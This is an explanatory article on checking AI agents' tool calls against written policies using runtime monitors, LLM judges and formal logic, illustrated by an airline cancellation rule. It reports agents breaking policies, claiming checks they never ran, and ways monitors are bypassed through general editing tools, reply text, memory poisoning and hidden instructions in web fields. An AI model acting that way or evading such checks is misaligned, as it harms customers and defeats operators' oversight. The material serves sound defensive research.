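# Checking AI agents' actions against a written policy with formal logic

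## What it means to verify that an agent follows a policy

Companies let language models book flights, issue refunds, delete files and send messages for their customers. They usually give the model a written policy in ordinary language and rely on it to comply. With formal verification, people translate the policy into logical rules, often with a language model's help, and a program checks the model's actions against those rules, so companies rely less on the model to comply. Engineers have long used related methods on hardware and safety-critical software. In both settings, a proof holds only under stated assumptions, which are the source of most of the difficulty.

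### One example and its terms

An airline's policy might let its agent cancel a reservation only if the customer has not yet flown any flight on it and the booking is at most 24 hours old. This example, from *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), simplifies the airline policy of τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. The fuller version also lets the agent cancel business-class bookings and, for insured customers, cancel for health or weather reasons.

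An *agent* here is a language model that acts by calling tools over several steps. Each *tool call* names a function, supplies its arguments (cancel a reservation, number RES123, reason "other") and returns a result. The *trace* of a run is the ordered record of its calls, arguments and results. In a short trace, the agent might look up RES123, compute that 12 hours have passed since booking, and then cancel the reservation. This trace doesn't show whether the customer had already flown the outbound leg.

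The *policy* is the natural-language document that sets out what the agent may, must and must not do. A *rule* is one of its requirements written as a logical formula. In plain English, He and colleagues' rule on flown flights says that before every call that cancels a reservation, the trace must contain a call that checked the same reservation and confirmed that it had no flown flights. This is slightly stricter than the policy sentence it came from, because a cancellation without the check breaks the rule even if the customer never boarded a plane. The formula refers to the trace, and without the check the trace doesn't show whether any flights were flown.

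*Predicates* are the statements inside a rule that are true or false at a given step, such as "the booking is at most 24 hours old". A *monitor* is a program that evaluates the rules on each proposed tool call before the call runs. It returns a *verdict*, allow or deny. For a finished trace, the verdict is either that the run complied or that it broke a particular rule.

### Three ways to check a cancellation

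The simplest check is the agent's own judgement. The model has the policy in its instructions, along with the conversation and tool results so far, and decides whether to cancel. It can skip the flown-flight check, take the customer's word for the booking date or get the subtraction wrong. The cancellation tool does not enforce the policy, so it will carry out a wrong call without an error message. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a 26-billion-parameter model on the τ²-bench airline tasks and found that 66.3% of its data-changing calls (234 of 353) broke the encoded policy clauses. The figure drops to 36.8% under a looser reading of the customer-confirmation clause, so such rates should be quoted with the reading used. Stronger models do better but are still not reliable. In He and colleagues' runs of 50 airline tasks, 64% of GPT-5.4-mini's runs and 82% of the larger Claude Opus 4.6's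 were free of violations.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that decides in ordinary language whether an action complies with the policy. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), the judge receives the whole conversation, the policy text, a checklist for the tool being called and the pending call, and returns pass or block. It needs the conversation because whether a call to cancel RES123 complies can depend on what happened earlier. A judge needs no formal rules, and it can assess questions that are hard to formalize, such as whether a customer's story counts as a health reason.

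An LLM judge can also misread the evidence it has. *PROBE* (2026) measured this in a simulated flight-booking service. The judge received the text of one policy, the relevant part of the conversation and the tool evidence, and answered with a label and a one-sentence reason. Two of the paper's authors labelled the same cases by hand and disagreed on one of 208. On the remaining 207, the judge reported a violation in 77% and the people in 20%. For one policy, which required explicit confirmation from the customer before any change to a booking, every violation the judge reported was a false alarm. In a separate test, repeated calls to the judge agreed on more than 90% of labels, so a judge can be wrong even when its answers are consistent. The comparison covers one judge and four policies that call for some interpretation, which is too little to estimate a general error rate for LLM judges.

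Other results are more favorable to judges. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), on coding agents, reports strong agreement between judges and human annotators on three narrow checks, including whether the agent had left its environment intact. Agreement was lower when the judge had to follow every action through a long log and decide whether together they met the instructions. *OmniStepBench* (2026) attributes many undeserved passes to judges that mistook plausible text for completed work. In the airline's case, such a judge would accept the agent's sentence "I have confirmed that you haven't flown yet" although the trace contains no such check.

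A judge may also spot a problem without the system acting on it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations in which the automated gate had reported no failures. In a corpus of 220 conversations, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but its scoring form had no category for most of them, and the gate did not use the scores. A judge also helps unevenly as a live guard. In He and colleagues' comparison, it raised the share of violation-free airline runs from 64% to 76% for GPT-5.4-mini but left it at 82% for Claude Opus 4.6.

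A logical check takes as input the proposed call, the trace so far, the rules, and facts from sources that the operator trusts. It does not use the policy text or the agent's explanations. Yu and colleagues' monitor, for example, takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim to have verified something does not affect the result.

Suppose the customer booked RES123 26 hours ago and the agent tries to cancel it without first checking whether any flights have been flown. The monitor searches the trace for that check, finds none and denies the call. The agent then runs the check, which confirms that the customer has not flown, and tries again. The first predicate is now true, but the monitor subtracts the booking time from the current time, finds that 26 hours exceeds the 24-hour limit and denies the call again. The same inputs always produce the same verdict,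 and anyone with the trace and the rules can redo the calculation. The verdict can still be wrong if the rule contains the wrong number or the database contains the wrong booking time, and repeating the calculation will then give the same wrong verdict.

### What a proof of compliance depends on

None of these systems can prove unconditionally that an agent follows a policy. Each proof assumes that the rule expresses what the policy means, the facts given to the rule are true, the checker evaluates the rule correctly, and no action bypasses the checker. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) states all four assumptions for its monitor, which is written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. The paper proves that the monitor allows a call only when the call satisfies the formal rules. The guarantee covers the calls that run, not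 the model's reasoning. An agent can reason badly about RES123 and still comply, as long as the bad call never runs.

The first condition fails if the translator writes "at most 24 hours before departure" where the policy means "at most 24 hours after booking". Every proof is still valid, but it is about the wrong rule. The condition can also fail if the translation leaves out part of the policy. Sankar and colleagues formalize only the parts of each policy that a monitor can enforce on tool calls, and they point out that their proofs cannot detect mistakes or omissions in the formalization.

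A correct rule can also give the wrong result if the facts it is applied to are false. If the airline's database took a few hours to record that a flight had flown, a monitor could approve a cancellation after the customer had landed. Something similar happened in Sankar and colleagues' experiments, where a separate language model stood in for the screen on which customers confirm a change. They audited 88 episodes in which an LLM judge had objected although the monitor had allowed every call. In some, the stand-in had produced a false confirmation, and the monitor had allowed a call because of it. Other objections concerned requirements that the formal rules did not include. In other episodes, the judge had ignored good evidence when it objected to 18 activations of phone roaming that the monitor had allowed because the line was abroad. A disagreement between the monitor and the judge therefore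 does not by itself show which is wrong.

The third condition, a correct checker, has the strongest support. Sankar and colleagues prove that their checker is correct. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran one set of rules over 483 recorded attacks with three existing checking programs, one of which has a formally verified core. All three flagged the same 347 attacks. This agreement is good evidence that the checkers apply the rules correctly, but it doesn't show whether the rules are good ones. The rules also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs in another collection.

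The fourth condition is that every access must pass the check, long known in computer security as *complete mediation*. If the airline also gives its agent a general tool for editing database records, the agent can cancel RES123 by changing a field, and a monitor attached only to the cancellation tool won't check that change. An agent can also bypass the check through ordinary text. Sankar and colleagues' monitor checks only tool calls, and when they tested it against attacks whose harm lay in the wording of the agent's reply, the attacks still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes, compared with 41.0% without the monitor.

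### Safety, liveness and the moment of checking

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. The airline rule is a safety property because it forbids any cancellation that fails either test. Any violation happens at a definite step, the call that cancels, so a monitor can stop it there.

A *liveness property* requires that something eventually happens. He and colleagues give the example of an agent that must read a file back after writing it, to confirm the result. No unfinished trace can violate this requirement, since the agent might still read the file at its next step. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), which presents a language for rules over traces, therefore leaves such requirements out of the live check and evaluates them when the run is over. Blocking would not help much anyway, because a monitor can refuse a call but cannot make the agent issue one. The distinction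 also affects how to interpret a record with no violations, since an agent that refuses every cancellation request satisfies the airline rule but is useless.

A check can take place before, during or after a run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies, of which 15 check before the run, 8 during it and 6 after it. The other 9 have no defined time for the check.

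Before the run, when no tool has changed anything yet, a program can check the agent's plan. It follows every branch and rejects the plan if any path reaches the cancellation without a check for flown flights. This requires a complete plan, and the agent may later depart from it. During the run, a monitor can use the actual tool results, but it cannot examine calls the agent has not yet proposed. If a customer wants to cancel two linked bookings, the monitor may allow the first cancellation and only then discover that the second booking is too old to cancel.

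After the run, the whole trace is available, so a checker can give a definite verdict even on a liveness requirement. By then the airline has cancelled the reservation, so the check can't prevent the cancellation, but it can be used for auditing and training. Elkoussy and Perez use one set of rules both to block calls during a run and to score finished traces, so that agents are evaluated by the standard enforced while they work.

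### Origins

These ideas are older than language models. A *reference monitor*, a concept from 1970s computer security, is a component that stands between programs and protected resources, mediates every access and is small enough to verify. *Runtime verification* checks the trace of a running system against a formal specification. It suits language models because it needs no access to the system's internals. For example, Kekatos and colleagues' monitors use the messages, tool calls and results, but not the model's reasoning. *Model checking* explores the states that a model of a system can reach and tests whether every path meets a specification. The specification is often written in temporal logic, which has operators for order in time such as "always", "eventually" and "before". Elkoussy and Perez trace its standard form to Amir Pnueli's 1977 work.

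Researchers began to apply these methods to language-model agents in about 2024. That year, one group translated constraints into temporal logic to filter out unsafe robot plans, and GuardAgent used a language model to turn written safety requirements into executable checks. Monitors for tool calls soon followed. The seven systems in Dantas and colleagues' survey that intervene during a run all date from 2025 or 2026, as does ShieldAgent, which attaches probabilities to its rules.

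## Choosing which risks the rules should cover

A monitor can deny a call only if some rule forbids it, so a team has to decide which failures to cover before writing any rules. Some failures are easy to see in the tool calls, such as an agent opening a file it has no permission to read, but others, such as a false statement in a reply, may leave no sign there. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) divides the failures of web agents, which operate websites through a browser, into seven categories. It reports the accuracy of ShieldAgent, a guard that applies weighted rules to another agent's actions, for each category, which gives some evidence about where rules help.

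### Seven categories of failure

The table gives one example of failure for each definition in the paper's appendix. The examples for access, content, hallucination and instruction adherence come from *Agent-SafetyBench* by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024), a set of 2,000 test cases for agents. The deleted customer record is adapted from an example in *ST-WebAgentBench* by Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), which tests web agents on business software. The loop and the locked account come from Chen and colleagues' definitions.

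| Category | Example of a failure | What a rule has to refer to | Can tool calls and results settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access restriction**: the agent stays within the areas it has authorization for | An agent calls a database tool that only administrators may use | The account's role and the tool or record requested | Yes, if the role comes from the login system |
| **Content restriction**: the agent handles private or harmful content as the policy requires | An agent emails confidential experimental results to a collaborator at another company | What the content is and who will receive it | Yes if the data carries a label; otherwise something has to read and classify it |
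| **Hallucination**: the agent gives false or misleading information when someone asks for information | An agent reports an infection rate of 50% without calling the tool that would have shown the figure to be wrong | The statement and the source it should match | Rarely. The trace shows whether the agent consulted a source, but not whether its wording agrees with the source |
| **Instruction adherence**: the agent keeps to the user's instructions and limits | Told to raise the priority of groups with profits above 100,000 yuan, an agent also raises a group with 85,000 | The user's conditions and the arguments of each call | Yes for numbers, names and dates, once someone has turned the request into conditions |
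| **Operational restriction**: the agent observes limits on how it may act, such as asking permission first | An agent deletes a customer record without asking | The sensitive action and an earlier confirmation of it | Mostly. The order of events is clear, but a free-text "yes" may need interpretation |
| **Typical error patterns**: the agent avoids common malfunctions | An agent repeats the same step in an infinite loop | Earlier calls with the same arguments, and a limit on repeats | Yes for exact repeats |
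| **Long-term risks**: the agent avoids actions with delayed consequences | Repeated failed logins lock the user's account | A running count, sometimes across several runs | Yes, if someone knows the threshold in advance and the system keeps the count |

Instruction adherence has a practical problem that the table doesn't show. A company can write its access rules once, but every user request brings new conditions and would need new rules. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, point out that these rules must be written either by a language model, which may get them wrong, or by the user, who is unlikely to write formulas. They recommend rules that apply to all of an agent's tasks.

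### Why permissions suit logic better than content or truth

Chen and colleagues print sample rules for GitLab, a software-development platform whose company handbook serves as one of their policy sources. In slightly shortened form, with ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "implies", they are:

- Access: confidential ∧ ¬authorized → ¬delete
- Content: illegal → ¬create
- Hallucination: ¬consistent with source → ¬send to user

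All three formulas are simple, and a program can evaluate any of them immediately when it knows which predicates are true. The access rule needs a confidentiality label and a permission record, and many companies already keep both in a database. The content rule needs a decision about whether the text or image is illegal. ShieldAgent can call moderation services to decide this, but these programs, which classify harmful material, sometimes make mistakes. The hallucination rule needs a comparison between a sentence and its source. An LLM judge would make much the same comparison without any formula, so the logic adds little certainty.

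The hallucination rule also has a weaker basis in the policy. Chen and colleagues trace the access and content rules to handbook pages but list the source of the hallucination rule as an "empirical policy". A handbook written for people may have no clause about inventing facts.

Hallucination is easier to check when the invented fact appears in a tool call. Levy and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes up a bank account number while filing an expense claim. Their test can catch the invented number without interpreting prose because it compares the values the agent enters with known correct ones. A deployed monitor wouldn't have the correct values, but it could require the account number to appear in the user's message or an earlier tool result. This check would still miss a false statement in the agent's reply.

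Hong and colleagues examined the requirements in three agents' whole policies and asked whether ordinary program code could enforce each one. Code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for the airline agent of τ²-bench, 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant, and 34 of 57 for an assistant that works with medical records, or 74% overall. Most of these 93 enforceable requirements needed only a check on a single call, such as whether the customer who asks for a cancellation owns the ticket. Only 5 needed rules about the order of calls or the flow of information.

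The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, unsupported statements, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For example, an airline agent should collect the customer's details before the trip details, but it does both by talking, so it makes no tool call between the two steps that code could check. The 74% figure is a rough guide because a language model generated the medical policy and the other two policies cover only two kinds of work.

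### How accuracy varies between categories

Chen and colleagues built their test set, ShieldAgent-Bench, by adapting task templates from ST-WebAgentBench and from WebArena, an earlier benchmark for web agents. They added sensitive details such as access tokens. The resulting 960 instructions cover six web environments: an online shop, a content-management system, a Reddit forum, GitLab, a map service and SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records.

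The researchers first recorded runs in which a web agent followed every policy. They then attacked the same agent to make it break at least one policy per instruction. An *agent-based* attack plants misleading examples in the agent's memory or knowledge base, and an *environment-based* attack alters elements of the web page. Human annotators reviewed each run's safe or unsafe label and its list of broken policies.

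The paper gives the size of the set as 2,000 in its introduction, 3,000 in its abstract and 3,110 in its description of the data. The figure to use is 3,110, because the runs in the paper's table of environments add up to that number, with 900 from GitLab. The description of the data calls all 3,110 runs unsafe, but the table counts 1,555 as safe and 1,555 as unsafe.

Chen and colleagues compared ShieldAgent with three other guards. In direct prompting, the language model GPT-4o receives the complete policy and gives an overall verdict. In the rule-by-rule method, GPT-4o checks each rule separately, and the run counts as unsafe if GPT-4o reports any violation. GuardAgent generates executable checks from the same policy. Each table cell gives the percent accuracy for agent-based attacks, then for environment-based attacks.

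| Category | Direct prompting | Rule by rule | GuardAgent | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access restriction | 68.2 / 75.0 | 83.4 / 85.0 | 77.0 / 89.3 | 92.0 / 95.1 |
| Content restriction | 78.6 / 81.6 | 85.9 / 86.2 | 77.6 / 88.2 | 89.2 / 92.7 |
| Hallucination | 76.3 / 73.3 | 74.0 / 76.7 | 80.3 / 88.1 | 85.5 / 86.7 |
| Instruction adherence | 78.0 / 74.9 | 85.0 / 83.2 | 87.7 / 86.3 | 93.3 / 95.2 |
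| Operational restriction | 69.2 / 73.5 | 87.9 / 88.0 | 85.3 / 83.1 | 93.0 / 91.0 |
| Typical error patterns | 74.3 / 70.3 | 70.5 / 69.3 | 84.7 / 77.7 | 88.7 / 89.3 |
| Long-term risks | 68.8 / 82.0 | 87.0 / 83.0 | 76.9 / 80.9 | 91.3 / 92.0 |

ShieldAgent scores lowest on hallucination, at 85.5% and 86.7%. Hallucination is also the only category in which another guard beats it, with GuardAgent reaching 88.1% under environment-based attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest that detecting hallucinations often requires knowledge that the policy doesn't contain.

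The first two columns of figures give a cleaner comparison, because both methods rely on GPT-4o and differ mainly in whether it considers the rules one at a time. Going rule by rule raised accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points on access restriction, 14 to 19 on operational restriction, and 5 to 7 on content. Accuracy on hallucination fell by about 2 points under one attack and rose by about 3 under the other, while accuracy on typical error patterns fell slightly under both. Checking rules separately therefore seems to help most when a rule refers to permissions and confirmations. The poor result on loops may be due more to GPT-4o than to the use of rules, since a short program can count identical calls exactly.

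Every unsafe run in these results came from an attack on a single web agent, and failures without an attacker may look different. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so a current one would probably narrow some of the gaps. Even ShieldAgent's 95.1% on access is a measured accuracy, with language models supplying many of the facts, so it is weaker than the guarantee a monitor can give when it reads permissions from a database.

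### What other lists add

Levy and colleagues reached their categories by a different route. They drew up ten candidates from incident summaries and published safety frameworks, asked ten senior people in business which agent behaviors they would not accept, and merged the results into six. The current version of their benchmark attaches 3,057 policy instances to 375 tasks. (Chen and colleagues' comparison describes an older version with 234 tasks and three kinds of risk.)

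Most of the six categories overlap with Chen and colleagues' list. Boundary and scope, with 1,120 policy instances, is close to access restriction, and user consent (322) is part of operational restriction. Strict execution (959) forbids invented data and improvised actions, so it covers parts of hallucination and instruction adherence. Robustness and security (386) covers sensitive data and hidden instructions, such as a command an attacker typed into a "Job Title" field. Error handling (118) requires an agent to report a blocked page or a missing value instead of carrying on.

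Hierarchy adherence (152) has no direct counterpart in ShieldAgent-Bench. It covers conflicts between instructions, as when a company requires new code repositories to be private and a user asks for a public one. Levy and colleagues rank the organization's policy first, the user's preferences second and the task third. A team that expects such conflicts has to build a ranking into its rules, or the monitor may have to enforce two requirements that no single action can satisfy. Long-term risks, however, do not appear among the six.

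Zhang and colleagues classify their test cases by the resulting harm. Their eight categories are leaked data, lost property, the spread of unsafe or false information, physical harm, breaches of law or ethics, loss of availability, harmful code, and unsafe text that a model produces without using tools. This list helps a team think about consequences, but it doesn't specify what a monitor should look for, because the same harm can have different causes. For example, a customer can lose money because the agent acted on a phishing email, entered the wrong amount or deleted a file.

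The two benchmarks are therefore scored differently. Levy and colleagues mostly use fixed functions that compare page addresses, count actions or match text. Zhang and colleagues needed a language model to decide whether a run was safe. On 200 runs, GPT-4o got 75.5% of the labels right, and a model they trained for this got 91.5%.

Some cases involve harms that an ordinary policy has no clause for. A user asks for the air conditioner to run at 10°C all night, and the agent sets it. Another user, whose profile gives his age as 14, asks for night jobs, and the agent suggests work as a porter. In both cases the agent has permission to make the call and does what the user asked, so rules about permissions and instructions would allow it. A team could set a minimum temperature or an age limit, but only if it had thought of the problem first. Harm can also come from a call the agent fails to make,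 such as setting off the alarm when a fire breaks out, and blocking calls cannot prevent that.

People also disagree about what common sense requires. Hong and colleagues cite a benchmark that treats following instructions too rigidly as unsafe, but they argue that strict obedience may be better when an agent updates medical records. Of the 80 agent-safety benchmarks they reviewed, 61% stated no safety requirements and only 9% stated requirements that someone could verify. They tried to recover rules from the test cases of some of the other benchmarks and gave up, partly because the cases conflicted. In one benchmark for customer-management agents, the agent was supposed to refuse a question about a sales lead on privacy grounds but answer a nearly identical one.

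### A procedure for choosing coverage

*Risky-Bench* (2026) criticizes safety tests that start from predefined harm categories rather than the constraints of a particular deployment. The same objection applies to a team that copies its rules from a published list. It is better to start from the agent's own tools, then check published lists for gaps.

The **list of irreversible tools** should include every tool whose effects nobody can fully undo, such as those that make payments, delete records or change a running system. It should also include tools that send or display information, because nobody can take back a disclosure. A general tool, such as one that edits any database record, should appear under every irreversible action it makes possible. The airline's list would include cancelling a reservation and issuing compensation, as well as looking up a booking if the lookup can reveal another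 passenger's details.

For every tool on the list, the team notes each policy clause that limits its use, the predicates a rule would need, and where a monitor could find the facts. One clause often needs several rules. The GitLab clause behind the access rule above forbids people to access, modify, delete or disseminate confidential information without authorization, but the rule covers only deletion. If a clause is too vague to check, the team can sometimes replace it with a narrower one. Hong and colleagues discuss a clause that forbids an airline agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A monitor could instead block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That is easy to check, but it would hold up a customer who asks in other words, and the agent could still offer compensation in its reply.

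The policy may have no clause for some tools, which usually means it has a gap. Hazard analysis, a set of methods from safety engineering, can help fill the gap by working back from possible harms to the requirements that would prevent them. When Hong and colleagues ran an automated hazard analysis for the medical-records assistant, it produced 5,138 candidate requirements. They sampled and merged these down to 38 without expert review because they wanted a plausible policy for testing. A hospital would need medical staff to choose the requirements. Few teams could formalize thousands of them, so it makes sense to start with those that cover tools whose actions can't be undone.

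**Record what stays unchecked.** The record should include clauses without a rule, clauses that a rule covers only in part, and harms that the team knows about but the policy doesn't mention. It should also say who or what handles each of them, for example an LLM judge or a member of staff. Part of the airline's record might look like this:

| Tool or output | Requirement | Formal check | What stays unchecked |
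|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a reservation | The customer has not flown any of its flights | Flight status in the booking record | Errors in the record |
| Cancel a reservation | The customer owns the booking | Customer number against booking owner | Whether the person in the chat is that customer, unless the system verifies the login |
| Issue compensation | The customer has explicitly asked for it | Exact word in the customer's reply | Offers that the agent makes in text |
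| Reply to the customer | The agent gives only information from the customer or the tools | None | The whole requirement; an LLM judge reviews samples |

A full record for the τ²-bench policy would list at least nine requirements with no formal check, by Hong and colleagues' count. The team should repeat the exercise whenever the agent gets a new tool, since the existing rules may not apply to it.

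## Turning a written policy into formal rules

After a team chooses which clauses to cover, it translates them into formulas that a monitor can evaluate. The usual steps are to split the document into individual requirements, define a vocabulary of predicates, choose a logic, write the formulas, test them, and have a person who knows the policy review the result. Language models now write many of the formulas.

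*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines a correct translation as one where the written policy and the formal policy lead to the same decision in every state the deployment can reach. A program can't test this directly, because it would need a formal version of the written policy to compare against, and producing that version is the task of translation.

### The airline policy as formulas

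The simplified airline policy allows a cancellation only if none of the booking's flights have been flown and the booking is at most 24 hours old. Each requirement gets its own rule, so that a denial can show which one failed. The words "only if" make both requirements necessary for a cancellation, but they don't oblige the agent to cancel every booking that meets them.

The vocabulary comes next. Two predicates are enough for the first requirement:

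- Cancel(i, r): the call at step i cancels reservation r.
- Unflown(j, r): the call at step j checked reservation r, and the result showed no flown flights.

The second requirement needs two numbers, time(i) for the time of step i and booked(r) for the time of the booking. Each term also needs a description in plain language. The description of booked(r) should state whether the booking time is when the customer reserves or when the customer pays. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), in which Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes its own products, calls these descriptions the most important factor in accuracy, because a language model relies on them to connect ordinary sentences with the formal terms.

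With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", the rules are:

1. ∀i ∀r: Cancel(i, r) → ∃j < i: Unflown(j, r)
2. ∀i ∀r: Cancel(i, r) → time(i) − booked(r) ≤ 24 hours

The first rule accepts a check no matter how old it is, so a customer could board the plane between the check and the cancellation. The team could require a check within the last five minutes, but the policy doesn't mention a time limit. Translators often find such gaps, and the policy's owner should fill them rather than the translator.

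### Choosing a logic

The two rules above use first-order logic, which can refer to every step and every reservation. Other logics are simpler to evaluate or have better tools, but each leaves something out.

| Logic | What a team can express | Limits for the airline rules |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional rules | Combinations of true/false predicates with "and", "or", "not" and "if" | No reservation numbers, arithmetic or order in time. Other code has to work out whether "this reservation was checked" is true |
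| Temporal logic | The order of events, such as no cancellation before a check | The standard form can't compare reservation numbers or subtract times, so the team needs a copy of the rule for each reservation |
| First-order rules over traces | Statements about all calls and all reservations | Evaluating a recorded trace is easy, but proving that no possible trace breaks the rules can be very hard |
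| SMT formulas | Arithmetic, text and true/false conditions. A solver can also search for a case that breaks a rule | The team has to encode order in time, for example with a variable that records an earlier check |
| Cedar | Who may do what to which resource, and under what conditions | Each decision concerns one request. Earlier calls count only if the application supplies them as data |

Temporal logic's compact operators are easy to confuse. For a single reservation, the first rule becomes ¬cancel **W** unflown. The operator **W**, "weak until", forbids cancellation until a check has shown no flown flights, but doesn't require that such a check ever happen. Ordinary "until", **U**, does require it, so a run in which the customer only asks about baggage would break the rule. Standard temporal logic describes infinite traces, but an agent's run ends, so Dantas and colleagues define compliance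 with a version for finite traces.

SMT formulas suit the 24-hour limit but are awkward for sequences of events. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) translated safety requirements for dialysis machines into SMT formulas. Some requirements said that the blood pump must stop and stay stopped, which the formulas could only approximate with conditions on the machine's current state.

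AWS developed Cedar as a language for permissions. A Cedar rule names a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and any conditions. Cedar denies a request unless some rule permits it, and a rule that forbids a request overrides every rule that permits it. The airline policy could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"CancelReservation", resource)
when { resource.hoursSinceBooking <= 24 && resource.flownFlights == 0 };
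```

This version reads the flight status from the booking record and doesn't require the agent to have looked it up. It is closer to the policy sentence than the first-order rule is, but it works only if the program that evaluates it has access to the record.

Some policies concern where information came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog, a language of if-then rules that derive new facts from known ones. Such rules can track a secret, or text from an untrusted source, through a series of calls and forbid the agent from sending out anything derived from it.

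Teams can also combine approaches by having a monitor keep a list of the reservations the agent has checked and update it after each tool result. A propositional or Cedar rule then only has to look up RES123 in the list. This makes the rule simpler, but the code that keeps the list must also be correct.

### Two mistakes that produce valid formulas

Suppose an employee summarizes the first requirement as "check the flown status before cancelling". The summary doesn't mention which reservation to check, and a translator might write:

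∀i ∀r: Cancel(i, r) → ∃j < i ∃s: Unflown(j, s)

Here a check of any reservation s permits the cancellation of r. Another employee might summarize the policy as "if the customer hasn't flown, the agent can cancel". This puts the condition first, and a translator who follows the word order would reverse the implication:

∀i ∀r: (∃j < i: Unflown(j, r)) → Cancel(i, r)

This formula requires every call after a successful check to be a cancellation, but it does not restrict cancellations made without a check. The table shows each rule's verdict on the last call in five short traces, with the wrong verdicts in bold. All bookings are 12 hours old, so the age limit does not affect the verdicts.

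| Test trace | Correct rule | "Any reservation" | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check RES123: not flown. Cancel RES123 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Cancel RES123 without a check | Deny | Deny | **Allow** |
| Check RES456: not flown. Cancel RES123 | Deny | **Allow** | Deny |
| Check RES123: flown. Cancel RES123 | Deny | Deny | **Allow** |
| Check RES123: not flown. Look up baggage fees | Allow | Allow | **Deny** |

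A developer is most likely to try the first trace, which exposes neither mistake. Only the third trace exposes the mistake in the "any reservation" rule. The reversed rule gives the right verdict on that trace for a bad reason, which is that the agent had checked RES456 and then did something other than cancel it.

A parser accepts both wrong formulas, and some traces satisfy each one while others violate it. A program can check these properties from the formula alone, but it can't check whether the formula matches the policy unless it is also given the policy's intended meaning.

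### How often language models get the meaning right

*Planetarium* (2024), which measured this gap early on, tested translations into PDDL, a language that describes a starting state and a goal for a planning program, in simple domains such as stacking blocks. GPT-4o produced valid, seemingly correct descriptions in 94.4% of cases, but only 24.8% were correct in meaning. Dantas and colleagues, who call specification the bottleneck of the field, cite a range of 24.8% to 34.2% for one such benchmark. These numbers are mainly of historical interest because GPT-4o is now an old model and planning problems differ from company policies.

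The gap persists in later work. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a system on more than 200,000 pairs of requirements and temporal formulas from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices. Of the formulas it produced for new requirements, 86% could be satisfied in some cases and violated in others, but only 28% were logically equivalent to the reference formula. The system builds on Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller and older model than today's leading ones. Equivalence to a single reference is also a strict test, since an ambiguous sentence can have two defensible translations.

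*Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write SMT formulas. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in English, the trained model's first attempt was correct in 44.1% of cases, and at least one of ten attempts was correct in 55.2%. Before training, the figures were 15.6% and 21.9%.

Current large models have little trouble with syntax. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 translated 607 policies into rules that an operating system can enforce. Every rule compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. The translation cost $0.028 per policy, compared with an estimated $11 per rule for a software engineer. Most policies were simple, with 74% needing at most two enforcement clauses. However, compiling doesn't show that a rule is correct, since both wrong airline rules would also compile.

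Hall and Eiers tried to check meaning more closely with a *round trip*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 64 dialysis requirements into formulas, and the researchers then had the formulas translated back into English and formalized again. A solver found all 64 new formulas equivalent to the old ones. Of 144 requirements for a pain-medication pump, 135 matched at first and the other nine matched after one repair. The formulas kept their meaning through the round trip, but a wrong formula can also pass this test. A formula that wrongly requires "a check of any reservation" would be translated into that English phrase and then back into the same formula. To catch such an error, someone has to compare the English with the original policy. Hall and Eiers compared the wording automatically and found an average similarity of 96.2%, but they acknowledge that none of their tests directly measures faithfulness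 to the intended meaning.

Coverage is a separate measure from correctness, because a team can have rules for most of its policy and still have some of them wrong. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a language model to generate Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents, with a critic step that prompts revisions. On a benchmark for medical-records agents, these rules covered substantially more of the written requirements than earlier hand-coded ones.

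### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, first version November 2025) is the most detailed public account of a commercial system. It describes Automated Reasoning checks, an AWS service that tests a chatbot's answers against a company policy. The service judges statements such as "you are entitled to a refund" rather than tool calls (AWS offers a separate product for those, based on Cedar), but it has to formalize the policy first, just as a monitor's designers do.

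The service first splits the document into passages. For each passage, a language model picks out the statements it can formalize and writes data types, variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard notation for SMT solvers. If the result contains an error, such as bad syntax, the model receives the error message and tries again. To combine the passages, the service compares the descriptions of the variables, merges variables that seem to mean the same thing, and renames those that share a name but differ in meaning. The rules can use numbers, true/false values and fixed lists of options, but not "for every" or "there is". An and colleagues consider this sufficient because policies written for people rarely need complicated uses of those phrases.

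People can then correct the formal rules. A program warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules. Experts can read the formulas, and others can read an English version. The service builds this version from fixed templates because a language model could introduce new errors. Users can also write test questions with expected verdicts, or have a solver generate test cases from the rules.

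To check an answer, the service has three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver compares the translations. By default, the service continues only if all three agree in meaning, and otherwise it reports the answer as ambiguous. The main verdicts are:

- **Valid**: the rules and premises imply the conclusion.
- **Invalid**: they imply the opposite.
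- **Satisfiable**: the conclusion is possible but doesn't follow. If parental leave requires a year of service and a form, "you qualify because you have worked here for two years" leaves the form open.
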